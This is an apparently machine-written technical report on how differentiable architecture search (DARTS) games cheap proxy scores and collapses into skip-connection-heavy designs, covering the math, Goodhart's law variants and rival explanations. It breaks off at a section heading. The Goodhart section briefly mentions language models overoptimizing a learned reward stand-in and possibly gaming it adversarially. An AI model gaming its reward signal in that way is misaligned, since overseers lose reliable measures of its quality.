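# How automated model builders produce poor designs by optimizing cheap proxies of quality

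## How automated architecture search works and what it measures

A neural network passes its input through a series of mathematical operations, many of which contain adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights but does not choose the operations or how they connect. That plan is the network's architecture, which for a long time people mostly designed by hand. Neural architecture search uses a program to propose architectures, score them and return the one with the best score. In *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to the late 1980s, though it drew little attention until two Google researchers made it work with reinforcement learning in 2016.

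Measuring an architecture's quality takes so long that nearly every search optimizes a score that is faster to compute, and that score can keep improving after the designs have started to get worse. The best-studied case is DARTS (differentiable architecture search), a method from 2018. Its searches could end in networks built largely from skip connections, operations that pass their input on unchanged and have no learnable parameters.

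### Why judging a design means training it

An architecture has no accuracy of its own. Only an architecture with a particular set of weights does, and good weights come from training. So the usual definition of the problem, as White and colleagues give it, has one optimization inside another:

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a)$$

Here $a$ is an architecture from the set $A$ of allowed ones, $w$ is its weights, and $L$ is the loss, a measure of error that training reduces. $L_{train}$ is the loss on the training examples, and $L_{val}$ is the loss on a validation set kept out of training. The goal is to find the weights that fit the training data best for each architecture, then compare architectures by the validation loss those weights give.

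Mathematicians call this bilevel optimization. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) explains it with a manufacturer who sets a wholesale price and a retailer who decides how much to order at that price. The manufacturer cannot evaluate a price without working out the retailer's best response to it. In architecture search, the architecture corresponds to the price and the weights correspond to the order. A pair of choices counts as a solution only if the lower-level choice (the weights) is optimal for the upper-level one (the architecture). Bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method solves all of them.

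In practice, nobody finds the perfect weights for a large network, so researchers judge a design by its retrained accuracy. They train the finished design from random weights for as long as its eventual user would, then test it.

The early searches came fairly close to that standard, but they took a lot of computation. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. The program built each described network, trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. That accuracy was the reward, and reinforcement learning shifted the controller toward choices that had earned high rewards. The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs, the chips usually used to train networks. Its best design had an error rate of 3.65%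 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) later reported that the search ran for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days.

Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation by searching for a cell instead of a whole network. A cell is a small graph of operations that the program designs once and then stacks many times. They still tried 20,000 candidates on 500 GPUs for four days, about 2,000 GPU-days. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with evolution. The program kept a population of 100 trained networks. It repeatedly drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate one with one small random change, trained the copy and discarded the oldest network in the population. This search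 also tried 20,000 networks, on 450 GPUs for about a week, or 3,150 GPU-days.

Even these searches optimized accuracy after brief training, not retrained accuracy. Zoph and colleagues trained each candidate for 20 epochs, in a small version with few cells, and Real and colleagues trained theirs for 25. Zoph and colleagues then trained the 250 best architectures to convergence before picking a winner, while Real and colleagues enlarged their best 20 and trained them for 600 epochs. Using the quick score only to make a shortlist, and a much better measurement to make the final choice, takes a lot of compute but is good practice.

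*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) avoids training every candidate at length just to get one score and then discard the weights. It treats all the candidates as parts of one large graph containing every allowed operation and connection. This graph is trained as a single network, called a "search network" here and also known as a supernet or one-shot model. Each candidate uses the trained weights of the parts it includes, so scoring a new one takes almost no compute. The search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU, less than a thousandth of the GPU-hours the original method used. Its design had an error rate of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for a design from the 2,000-GPU-day search.

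By early 2018, weight sharing had given the field a score that took about a thousand times less computation than the old one. Pham and colleagues acknowledged a reason to doubt this score, which was that different architectures might need to use the same weights differently. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) is more direct, and lists among the major limitations of weight sharing that no single architecture can reach its best performance under it.

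### DARTS, step by step

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) kept the shared weights but dropped the sampling. Earlier programs treated the choice of architecture as a black box, repeatedly proposing a design and measuring it. *DARTS* turned the choice into a set of continuous numbers, so that gradient descent, which trains the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, could adjust the architecture too.

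**The cell.** A DARTS cell for images has seven nodes. Two hold the outputs of the two previous cells, four are intermediate, and one collects the results. Each node holds a block of intermediate data, and each edge from node $i$ to node $j$ carries an operation $o^{(i,j)}$. An intermediate node adds up what arrives from all earlier nodes:

$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}(x^{(i)})$$

The program chooses one of eight operations for each edge. Four are kinds of convolution, which slide small learned filters across the image. Two are pooling operations, which take the maximum or the average of neighboring values and have no weights. The last two are the skip connection and "zero", which outputs nothing and so represents a missing edge. The four intermediate nodes have two, three, four and five possible inputs, so a cell has 14 edges. The program designs two kinds of cell, one of which shrinks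 the image. White and colleagues put the number of distinct designs at $10^{18}$.

**The blend.** During the search no edge has to choose. It runs all eight operations and outputs a weighted average of their results:

$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o^{(i,j)})}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)})}\, o(x)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ are the architecture weights, and the fraction, called a softmax, converts them into positive shares that add up to one. The weights all start at zero, so each operation starts with a one-eighth share of its edge. Replacing the choice of one operation with a blend of all eight is called the continuous relaxation. Designing each of the two kinds of cell now means setting 112 numbers (14 edges times eight operations).

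**The two objectives.** Liu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images in half. The ordinary weights $w$ learn from one half, and the architecture weights learn from the other:

$$\min_\alpha L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

This is the earlier bilevel problem, with the continuous $\alpha$ in place of the discrete $a$. When Liu and colleagues trained both the network weights and the architecture weights on all the data instead of splitting it, the best cells had error rates of 4.16% or 3.56%, depending on the variant. Both were worse than the 3.29% for cells picked by random search. They suspected that the architecture weights had overfitted, meaning that they had adapted to chance features of the training images.

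**The shortcut.** Taken literally, the formula demands a complete training run before every adjustment of $\alpha$. DARTS takes one training step instead and treats the result as if it were the trained network:

$$\nabla_\alpha L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \approx \nabla_\alpha L_{val}(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{train}(w, \alpha),\ \alpha)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ denotes a gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and $\xi$ is the size of the step. Writing $w'$ for the weights after that step, the chain rule turns the right-hand side into

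$$\nabla_\alpha L_{val}(w', \alpha) - \xi\, \nabla^2_{\alpha,w} L_{train}(w, \alpha)\, \nabla_{w'} L_{val}(w', \alpha)$$

The first term asks how validation loss changes with the blend if the weights stay put. The second corrects for the fact that a different blend would have trained the weights differently. Computing the correction directly is expensive, so Liu and colleagues estimate it: they nudge the weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ forward and backward along the validation gradient and compare the training gradients at the two points,

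$$\frac{\nabla_\alpha L_{train}(w^+, \alpha) - \nabla_\alpha L_{train}(w^-, \alpha)}{2\epsilon}, \qquad w^\pm = w \pm \epsilon \nabla_{w'} L_{val}(w', \alpha)$$

Setting $\xi = 0$ drops the correction altogether. That is the "first-order" version of DARTS, which is faster and, in the 2018 results, worse.

A toy problem from the same paper shows the effect of the correction. It has a single $\alpha$ and a single $w$, with $L_{train} = w^2 - 2\alpha w + \alpha^2$ and $L_{val} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1$. The training loss equals $(w - \alpha)^2$, so the best weight is always $w = \alpha$. Substituting this into the validation loss gives $(\alpha - 1)^2$, which has its minimum of 0 at $\alpha = 1$. The first-order version instead follows the gradient of $L_{val}$ with respect to $\alpha$ while holding $w$ fixed. That gradient is $w - 2$, so the search stops only when $w$ and $\alpha$ both equal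 2, where the validation loss is 1. With the correction, the stopping point moves to $\alpha = 2/(1 + 2\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the step size. This is the correct answer when $\xi$ is one half, but any other step size leads to an $\alpha$ that does not minimize the validation loss.

In the full method, the program updates $\alpha$ once and then $w$ once, and repeats this for 50 epochs. Liu and colleagues knew of no guarantee that this converges, though in practice it did for suitable $\xi$.

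**Discretization.** The search ends with a blend of eight operations on every edge, which the program must reduce to a usable design. For each intermediate node, it ranks all the incoming operations except zero by their shares and keeps only the two strongest that come from different earlier nodes. It excludes zero partly because zero's share means little. Increasing that share just shrinks the node's output, and a later normalization step scales the output back up.

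Suppose an edge has only two candidates, a skip connection with an architecture weight of 1.0 and a convolution with a weight of 0.5. The exponentials are 2.72 and 1.65, so the shares are 2.72/4.37 = 0.62 and 1.65/4.37 = 0.38. During the search, the edge outputs 62% of its unchanged input plus 38% of the convolution's output, and the rest of the network adapts to that mixture. If the edge survives discretization, it keeps only the skip connection, and the convolution is removed along with everything it had learned. The size of the gap doesn't affect the result, so a convolution with a weight of 0.99 would also be removed, even though the two shares would be almost equal.

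**Retraining.** The program discards the weights from the search and keeps only the discrete cell. Liu and colleagues ran the whole search four times from different random starts, trained each resulting cell from scratch for 100 epochs, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. They then stacked that cell into a bigger network and trained it from new random weights for 600 epochs.

In the 2018 results, the chosen cell had an average error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10 over ten training runs, after four GPU-days of search. Selecting that cell took another GPU-day, and its final training took 1.5. The first-order version reached 3.00% after 1.5 GPU-days of search, while evolution had reached 2.55% with 3,150 GPU-days. Random search, which trained 24 random cells for 100 epochs and kept the best, reached 3.29% with the same four GPU-days. Liu and colleagues called random search competitive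 and credited the design of the search space. Most of the quality was therefore available without gradient-based optimization of the architecture weights. The optimizer reduced the error by about half a percentage point, in a procedure that included a round of real training to choose among four candidates.

### Where the optimized number departs from retrained accuracy

DARTS uses gradient descent to reduce the validation loss of its search network, but the goal is high accuracy in the final network, which is quite different from the search network.

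| | Search network | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on an edge | all eight, blended | one |
| Edges into an intermediate node | two to five | two |
| Weights | one set for all designs | its own, from scratch |
| Cells | 8 | 20 |
| Channels at the start (a measure of width) | 16 | 36 |
| Epochs of training | 50 | 600 |

DARTS measures how well eight operations work together when blended on an edge, but the final network keeps only one of them. Liu and colleagues noted this gap in their conclusion and suggested sharpening the softmax during the search, so that each edge moves toward a single operation before the others are removed. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Proximal Iterations* (2019) gives the need to derive a new architecture after the search as one reason DARTS performed below expectations.

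Weight sharing adds a separate error. The convolution in the example above learned its filters alongside a skip connection that already carried most of the signal. If it were trained alone, it would learn different and possibly much better filters, which the search does not measure.

The search also relies on incomplete training. The bilevel problem requires optimal weights at every step, but as *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) points out, DARTS approximates them with a single gradient step. This gives operations that help early, such as skip connections, an advantage over those that take a long time to become useful, such as convolutions, which start with random filters.

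The last gap is that the search network is shallower than the final one. Blending the candidates means running all of them on every edge, which takes a lot of memory, so Liu and colleagues limited the search network to eight cells and 16 channels to fit it on one GPU. A cell that works well in this shallow, narrow network may not work well in one with 20 cells.

A gap between a design's score in the search network and its score after retraining doesn't necessarily make the search choose badly. If every design scored two points lower in the search network, the ranking would be perfect and the gap wouldn't matter. The gap does damage when its size depends on the design, especially when it most inflates the scores of the kind of design the search is moving toward. The reinforcement-learning and evolutionary searches had gaps too, since they also used small networks and short training, but every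 candidate they scored was a discrete design with its own weights.

In this report, a proxy is a measurement that takes little compute and that someone optimizes in place of the quality they want. Examples include the validation loss of the search network and the scores that later researchers compute from untrained networks. Proxy gaming means improving a proxy in ways that do not improve the underlying quality, whether intentionally or not. It produces degenerate designs, which score well on the proxy but poorly once retrained, and which typically consist mostly of operations without parameters.

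### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it to control events. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

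Goodhart's law is too broad as a slogan. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms. The paper builds on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which has plainer examples.

The mildest form is regressional Goodhart, which is selecting on noise. If the proxy equals the true quality plus some random error, the candidate with the highest proxy value is probably good, but its error is probably positive too. Suppose retrained accuracies in a search space have a standard deviation of one point, the proxy adds an independent error with a standard deviation of half a point, and both are normally distributed. The expected true advantage is then $1^2/(1^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.8$ of the measured one, so a design that scores two points above average should turn out to be about 1.6 points above. Every imperfect proxy has this effect, but it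 does little harm because the top-scoring design still has the highest expected quality.

Extremal Goodhart is more serious. A relationship that holds in ordinary cases can fail at the extremes, where optimization searches. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two mechanisms to interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger. A cell made almost entirely of skip connections is an extreme case, unlike a cell with one or two.

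In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy doesn't improve the goal. For example, basketball players tend to be tall, but taking up basketball doesn't make someone taller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimized against a learned stand-in for human ratings, gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are often long, but a model that optimizes for length then produces longer answers that are no better. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, this mechanism requires an intervention, and merely choosing among finished algorithms by their test scores can't trigger it.

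DARTS doesn't fit that distinction neatly, because it doesn't choose among finished networks. An operation's share scales the gradient that reaches its weights, so an operation that falls behind also learns more slowly. Every change to the architecture weights therefore alters what the shared weights learn next, which changes the following measurement. On this reading, the search intervenes on what it measures, so the causal mechanism also applies.

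Adversarial Goodhart is the only variant that requires a second agent with aims of its own. For example, hopeful basketball players lie about their height. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell, colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes this as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, which makes sense for an economy full of people who respond to policy. It doesn't fit DARTS, because gradient descent follows the slope of a loss, and nothing in the algorithm represents retrained accuracy or a motive for evading it. Noise, extremes and broken causal links are enough to cause proxy gaming, and none of them requires an optimizer with aims of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also sets the adversarial case aside, on the grounds that the models of 2022 were too weak for it, but warns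 that later ones might not be.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the harm from optimizing a proxy depends heavily on the proxy's error. They write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ now stands for the discrepancy, and study how $G$ changes as the threshold for $M$ rises. If both $G$ and $\xi$ follow bell curves and $G$ varies more than $\xi$, the expected goal keeps rising without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the candidates that pass falls to zero. In this case, which they call benign, the proxy can no longer rank those candidates, but they are good. In another case, large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows and tend to occur where the goal is low. The expected goal then falls toward its minimum as the threshold $m$ rises, in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $b$ describes how quickly large errors become rare. With $b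 = 3$, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same range of outcomes, from useful through useless to harmful.

A decent correlation between a proxy and true quality in a random sample of designs is weak evidence that the proxy will hold up in a search. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will face, and that some proxies pass. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests a practical way to check, which is to optimize one measure and then estimate the true value with a second whose errors are independent of the first. The 100-epoch retraining in the 2018 DARTS paper was a partial check of this kind. The training was still short, but it used discrete cells with their own weights, which removed the two largest departures from the real goal. However, it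 came after the search had narrowed $10^{18}$ designs to four, so if all four were degenerate, it could only pick the least bad.

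## Theory of why the search favors skip connections

In DARTS, the designs whose quality the search network most overstated were full of skip connections. The setup doesn't obviously favor them, since every operation on an edge starts with the same share. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers traced the bias to several features of the search: networks with more skips train faster, skips compete with the convolutions they help, and all layers share a single set of architecture weights. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions, some of which have failed.

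### A theorem about training speed

*Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) proved a bound on how fast a search network learns, and the bound improves as the share of certain skip connections grows.

The proof required a simplified version of DARTS. The network is a single cell with $h$ nodes, numbered 0 to $h-1$. Each edge blends just three operations: zero, a skip connection and a convolution. A final layer turns the contents of the nodes into one predicted number, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the correct one. The architecture weights stay fixed while gradient descent trains the other weights.

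The theorem also assumes that the activation function (the nonlinear step in each convolution) is smooth, that the initial weights come from a normal distribution, and that no training example is a multiple of another. If the network is wide enough and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, then with high probability every training step satisfies

$$F_{k+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{4}\right) F_k$$

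where $F_k$ is the training loss after $k$ steps. A larger $\lambda$ guarantees a faster fall in the loss. Writing $p$ for an operation's share of its edge,

$$\lambda = C \sum_{s=0}^{h-2} \left(p^{conv}_{s \to h-1}\right)^2 \prod_{t=0}^{s-1} \left(p^{skip}_{t \to s}\right)^2$$

The constant $C$ depends only on the activation function and the data. Each term belongs to one node $s$ and multiplies the squared share of the convolution between $s$ and the last node by the squared shares of the skips leading into $s$. Zhou and colleagues describe each term as a path that reaches $s$ through skips and finishes with a convolution. The formula and that description cover the same skips in cells with three nodes, but different sets of skips in cells with more.

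Suppose a cell has nodes 0, 1 and 2, and the convolution has a share of 0.4 on both edges into node 2. The direct edge from node 0 contributes $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The path through node 1 contributes 0.16 times the squared skip share on the edge from 0 to 1. If that share is 0.3, the path contributes $0.16 \times 0.09 = 0.0144$. Doubling the share to 0.6 makes this $0.16 \times 0.36 = 0.0576$, four times as much, and raises the total from 0.174 to 0.218. The convolution's share on the edge from 0 to 1 doesn't appear in the formula, so increasing it would add nothing.

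This asymmetry arises from how training on one example changes the predictions for others. The proof uses a table called the Gram matrix, $G$, whose entry for two examples is large when the same change in the weights moves both predictions. A step of gradient descent multiplies the errors by roughly $I - \eta G$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\eta$ is the step size, so the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ sets the slowest rate at which error shrinks. Suppose two examples have gradients of length 1 with an overlap of 0.9, and the step size is 0.5. The eigenvalues of $G$ are then 1.9 and 0.1. The part of the error that the two examples share shrinks by 95% in one step, but the difference between their errors shrinks by only 5%.

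According to Zhou and colleagues, on edges that later nodes depend on, skips raise that smallest eigenvalue more than convolutions do, because a skip passes the signal on unchanged. Convolutions help more on edges into the last node, because no later node depends on those edges and a convolution has weights that can reduce the loss.

Some convolutions therefore raise the total in the formula a lot. In the three-node cell, doubling the convolution's share on the edge from 0 to 2 multiplies the total by 3.75, a much bigger gain than the skip gave. Five of the 14 edges in a DARTS cell lead into its last intermediate node, so a search that maximized $\lambda$ would keep convolutions there. But *Λ-DARTS* (Movahedi, Adabinejad and colleagues, 2022) reports 200-epoch searches in which DARTS ended with no operations with weights, and so no convolutions, in its normal cell, the kind that doesn't shrink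 the image. Stacking might explain this, because the last node of one cell feeds the next cell, so later layers depend on its edges. The theorem covers only one cell, so it can't show whether stacking is the cause.

### From faster training to a larger share

The theorem covers only training speed, so Zhou and colleagues explain the change in architecture weights with an informal argument. If skips make the training loss fall faster, they argue, skips also make the validation loss fall faster, because both sets of images come from the same distribution. DARTS adjusts the architecture weights to reduce validation loss, so it raises the skip's share. The softmax lowers the shares of the other operations on the edge to match, and discretization then removes those operations.

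The theorem covers a network quite unlike the one DARTS trains. The required number of channels grows with $n^2p^2/\lambda^2$, where $n$ is the number of training images and $p$ here is the number of pixels in each. Half of the CIFAR-10 training set is 25,000 images of 1,024 pixels, so $n^2p^2$ is about $6.6 \times 10^{14}$, before counting the theorem's unspecified constants. The DARTS search network starts with 16 channels. It also uses ReLU, an activation function with a kink, a classification loss instead of a squared one, and architecture weights that change after every step.

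A bigger problem is that $\lambda$ is only a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, so a cell with a higher guaranteed rate may still train more slowly than one with a lower guaranteed rate. If the skip's share on the edge from 0 to 1 falls to zero, the path through node 1 disappears from the formula, even if a convolution on that edge works well. Networks made only of convolutions do train, so the bound omits the convolutions' contribution, which is needed to compare them with skips.

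Treating training loss as a stand-in for validation loss is reasonable early in the search. If the weights were chosen without using either set of images, the two losses are equal on average. Once the weights have adapted to the training images, the training loss is typically lower, and a design that reduces it faster may do so partly by fitting chance features of those images. In DARTS searches, skip connections become dominant mostly after epoch 20 of 50, when it is less safe to assume the two losses are equal than it was at the start.

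The weakest part of the theory is the claim that skip connections gain share because they make validation loss fall faster. First-order DARTS measures only whether a larger skip share would lower the loss now, not whether it would help the network learn faster later. The full method, usually called second-order DARTS, also rewards an architecture for making the next training step more useful. If speed were the whole explanation, the second-order version should collapse more badly. In the 200-epoch results, however, both versions lost every operation with weights in the normal cell, and the second-order design was more accurate, at 94.85% on CIFAR-10 against 93.82%. These are only two results, but they are evidence against the theory.

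Zhou and colleagues tested the claim about speed directly. They built cells entirely from 3×3 convolutions, then replaced 0%, 37.5% or 62.5% of the convolutions, chosen at random, with skips. They stacked eight cells to make each network and trained it on CIFAR-10. Networks with more skips converged faster. This is better evidence than the theorem because it comes from networks of ordinary width. However, replacing a convolution with a skip also removes weights and makes the network shallower, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skips helped the signal pass through the network or just left less to train. The networks were also finished designs, so there were no architecture weights for training to change.

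### Wide and shallow cells

Searches other than DARTS also favor architectures that train quickly. In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) examined cells from several well-known searches, including DARTS, the weight-sharing search of Pham and colleagues, and the evolutionary search of Real and colleagues. They defined a cell's depth as the number of connections on the longest path from its inputs to its output, and its width as the combined width of its intermediate nodes, with a deduction for nodes that take inputs from other intermediate nodes. A cell with four intermediate nodes, each of width $c$, has a depth of at least 2 and a width of at most $4c$. The DARTS cell is close to the minimum depth and maximum width, with a depth of 3 and a width of $3.5c$, and the other cells also tended to be shallow and wide.

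Shu and colleagues then rewired the cells at random and trained the variants on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The original DARTS cell converged faster and more steadily than its rewired variants, and the wider, shallower variants beat the narrower, deeper ones. The differences were small at a tenth of the usual learning rate, but at ten times the usual rate one of the deep variants didn't converge. The wide cells also had smoother loss surfaces and less noisy gradients, both of which make gradient descent more reliable. But the trained wide cells did not necessarily classify new images better than other cells from the same search space.

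The formula from the convergence theorem gives one reason for the speed. It multiplies squared shares, which are all below one, so the terms shrink quickly with depth. With skip shares of 0.3, the factor is 0.09 for a node reached through one skip and 0.0007 for a node reached through three. Zhou and colleagues used the formula to compare a deep cell with one split into two shorter branches, each starting from the input. When the corresponding operations have equal strengths, the split cell has the higher guaranteed convergence rate.

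One result from Shu and colleagues seems to conflict with the theorem. When they kept a cell's connections and replaced its operations at random, the new cells converged at almost the same speed as the originals. They concluded that the types of operation matter little for convergence, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that adding skips speeds it up. These findings could both be right. The cells that Shu and colleagues altered were already wide and shallow, with most nodes connected directly to the inputs, so a skip had few long paths to shorten. Random replacement also may not have produced cells as dominated by skips as the most extreme ones in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Still, the result suggests that a skip doesn't give every cell a large advantage.

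The evolutionary search used no blend and no shared weights. Its brief training runs favored designs that learn quickly, and it ended with a fairly wide and shallow cell, but that cell was more accurate than the one from DARTS. Favoring fast learners can reduce accuracy somewhat, but it evidently doesn't have to produce a cell made of skips, so something about the DARTS search must turn a mild bias into a collapse.

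### Competition between a skip and its partner

*Fair DARTS* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) attributes the preference for skip connections to the way the search blends operations on an edge. When an edge adds its unchanged input to the output of a convolution, it resembles a block of a residual network, a successful type of hand-designed network from 2015. In that block the convolution only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes deep networks much easier to train. The skip connection is useful because it is combined with the convolution, but the softmax makes the two compete for a fixed total weight, and discretization may keep the skip connection and delete the convolution.

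The derivative of the softmax shows how this competition works. Let $g_o$ be the change in validation loss per unit of extra share for operation $o$, so a negative number means that the operation helps. The gradient for its architecture weight is

$$\frac{\partial L_{val}}{\partial \alpha_o} = p_o\left(g_o - \sum_{o'} p_{o'}g_{o'}\right)$$

An operation gains weight only if it helps more than the current average on its edge. Suppose a skip and a convolution each have a share of one half, with $g = -3$ for the skip and $g = -2$ for the convolution. The average is $-2.5$, so the gradients are $-0.25$ and $+0.25$. Gradient descent raises the skip's weight and cuts the convolution's, even though a stronger convolution would also reduce the loss. This fills the gap in the convergence argument, because the skip only has to be more helpful at the moment of measurement, regardless of whether the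 loss would fall faster later.

Zhou and colleagues reached a related conclusion from their own theory. They proved that if operations had independent strengths that didn't have to add up to one, strengthening any operation would lower the best achievable validation loss or leave it unchanged. The search would then tend to strengthen most operations together. So even under the convergence account, skip connections displace convolutions only when the search uses a softmax.

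Chu and colleagues ran DARTS on CIFAR-10 four times and counted how many of a cell's eight selected operations were skips. The count rose during the search and reached five in the most extreme run. On individual edges, the skip usually started to pull ahead a few epochs in, once the convolutions had begun to learn. That timing is consistent with the skip benefiting from the convolutions on the same edge, but also with a general advantage in training speed.

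The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The search chose one operation for each of 19 layers, and choosing a skip connection removed the layer. DARTS removed 11 layers, and the resulting network classified 66.4% of the images correctly. A version without the softmax competition removed one layer, and its network reached 75.6%.

Chu and colleagues say an operation has an "unfair advantage" when the advantage helps it win the competition more than it helps the final network perform. This definition is clear, but applying it requires knowing how the final network performs, so it can't identify the responsible operation in advance. The account is still useful because it predicts that either removing the skip connection's special advantage or letting operations gain strength independently should prevent the collapse, and later experiments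 tried both.

### One set of weights for many layers

Each copy of a cell in the search network has its own convolution filters, but all the copies share the same architecture weights, so the gradient for those weights is a sum of contributions from every layer. Movahedi and colleagues argued that this sum is the main reason the search favors skip connections.

They measured how well the layers agree by taking the gradient that each layer contributes for the operations' shares and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of layers. They call this average layer alignment, or $\Lambda$. It is 1 when all the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated on average. They measured it on NAS-Bench-201, a small search space of 15,625 cells, each with six edges and a choice of five operations per edge. In ordinary DARTS searches, alignment stayed between about 0.06 and 0.08.

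A search settles only when the gradient for the architecture weights reaches zero. Gradients at right angles can't cancel one another, however many layers there are. Under that assumption, and with the gradient restricted to directions that change the shares, Movahedi and colleagues proved that

$$\|\nabla_\alpha L_{val}\|^2 \ge \mu^2 \cdot N \cdot \min_\ell \|g_\ell\|^2$$

where $N$ is the number of layers, $g_\ell$ is the contribution from layer $\ell$, and $\mu$ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the softmax's derivative matrix. If no layer's contribution vanishes, the right-hand side can approach zero only through $\mu$. That happens when the softmax saturates, meaning that one operation on an edge has almost the entire share. With two operations, the derivative of a share with respect to its own weight is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at equal shares but only about 0.01 when one operation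 has 99%. The search can therefore come to rest because its shares have stopped responding, with the layers still pulling in different directions.

The gradients mostly favored convolutions in the first five layers and skips in the last five. Because gradients tend to shrink as they travel back from the output, the early layers contribute less to the sum. The final cell therefore suits the last layers, even though the early layers use it too.

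Movahedi and colleagues checked whether the first-order approximation in DARTS caused the low alignment. It probably didn't, because second-order gradients gave about the same alignment. They then found that the gradients arriving at corresponding nodes in different layers were strongly correlated, but the outputs of the convolutions were not. This fits a theory that each layer of a residual network makes a new correction to a running estimate instead of repeating an earlier one. If so, low alignment is partly a sign that the convolutions are making different and useful corrections.

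The proof is less decisive than it looks. Its bound depends on the weakest layer's gradient, and according to the same account, early layers have weak gradients, so the bound could be very small even without saturation. The measured average also doesn't show that the gradients of every pair of layers are at right angles, since some pairs may agree while others conflict. An average alignment of $-0.07$, not far from the observed values, would be enough for complete cancellation in a stack of 15 layers with equally strong gradients.

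DARTS searches of the usual length also stop well before saturation. In four searches in the original space, Chu and colleagues found that the largest final share was about 0.3 and the smallest was above 0.1. Equal shares among the seven operations they compared would be about 0.14 each. A much longer search may be heading toward saturation, but saturation can't explain why an ordinary search already favors skips by epoch 50. The stronger gradients from the later layers could still explain it.

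### Where the explanations disagree

The length of the search helps to distinguish these accounts. If skips only learned faster early on, more training should let the convolutions catch up. Under the competition and alignment accounts, more training should put the convolutions further behind. In the first, the skip's lead reduces both the convolution's share and its gradient, and in the second, the softmax moves closer to saturation over time. In the results that Movahedi and colleagues list, both versions of DARTS beat random search's 96.71% accuracy after searches of normal length, but fell well below it after 200 epochs. Faster early learning may therefore start the process, but another mechanism is needed to make the skips' lead last.

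If layers near the output dominate, a deeper search network should also make the problem worse. As evidence, Movahedi and colleagues point to NAS-Bench-201, where the search network is deeper than in the original setup. DARTS chose a cell with 54.30% accuracy there in all four runs, although the best available cell reaches 94.37%. But the benchmark also has different operations and connections, so depth may not be the cause. Even a clear effect of depth would not single out the alignment account, because skip connections help deep networks train more than they help shallow ones.

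In the ImageNet experiment, each of the 19 layers had its own architecture weights, so the choice made for one layer couldn't affect another through a shared cell. DARTS still replaced 11 layers with skips, so disagreement between layers that share a cell can't be necessary for collapse. It may well make collapse worse in ordinary DARTS, where Movahedi and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen designs rose and fell with alignment.

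The competition account fits the widest range of these results. It covers searches with and without shared cells, predicts that longer searches will do worse, and explains why the evolutionary search could favor designs that learn quickly without ending up with a useless one. It doesn't rule out the other two accounts, since training speed may be part of why a skip helps so much in the blend, and unequal gradients across layers could add to the skip's lead.

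All three accounts, though, depend on a skip's ability to carry a signal forward or a gradient back. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* gave DARTS a choice between a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose noise on some edges. The noise operation passes on neither its input nor a gradient, so it can't speed up training in the way the theorem describes or act as the skip in a residual block. Layers near the output may benefit less from another convolution, but that doesn't explain why noise would be better. Either noise helps the search network in some other way, or a large architecture weight is a poor sign that an operation is useful.

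## Experiments in which the search chose poor designs

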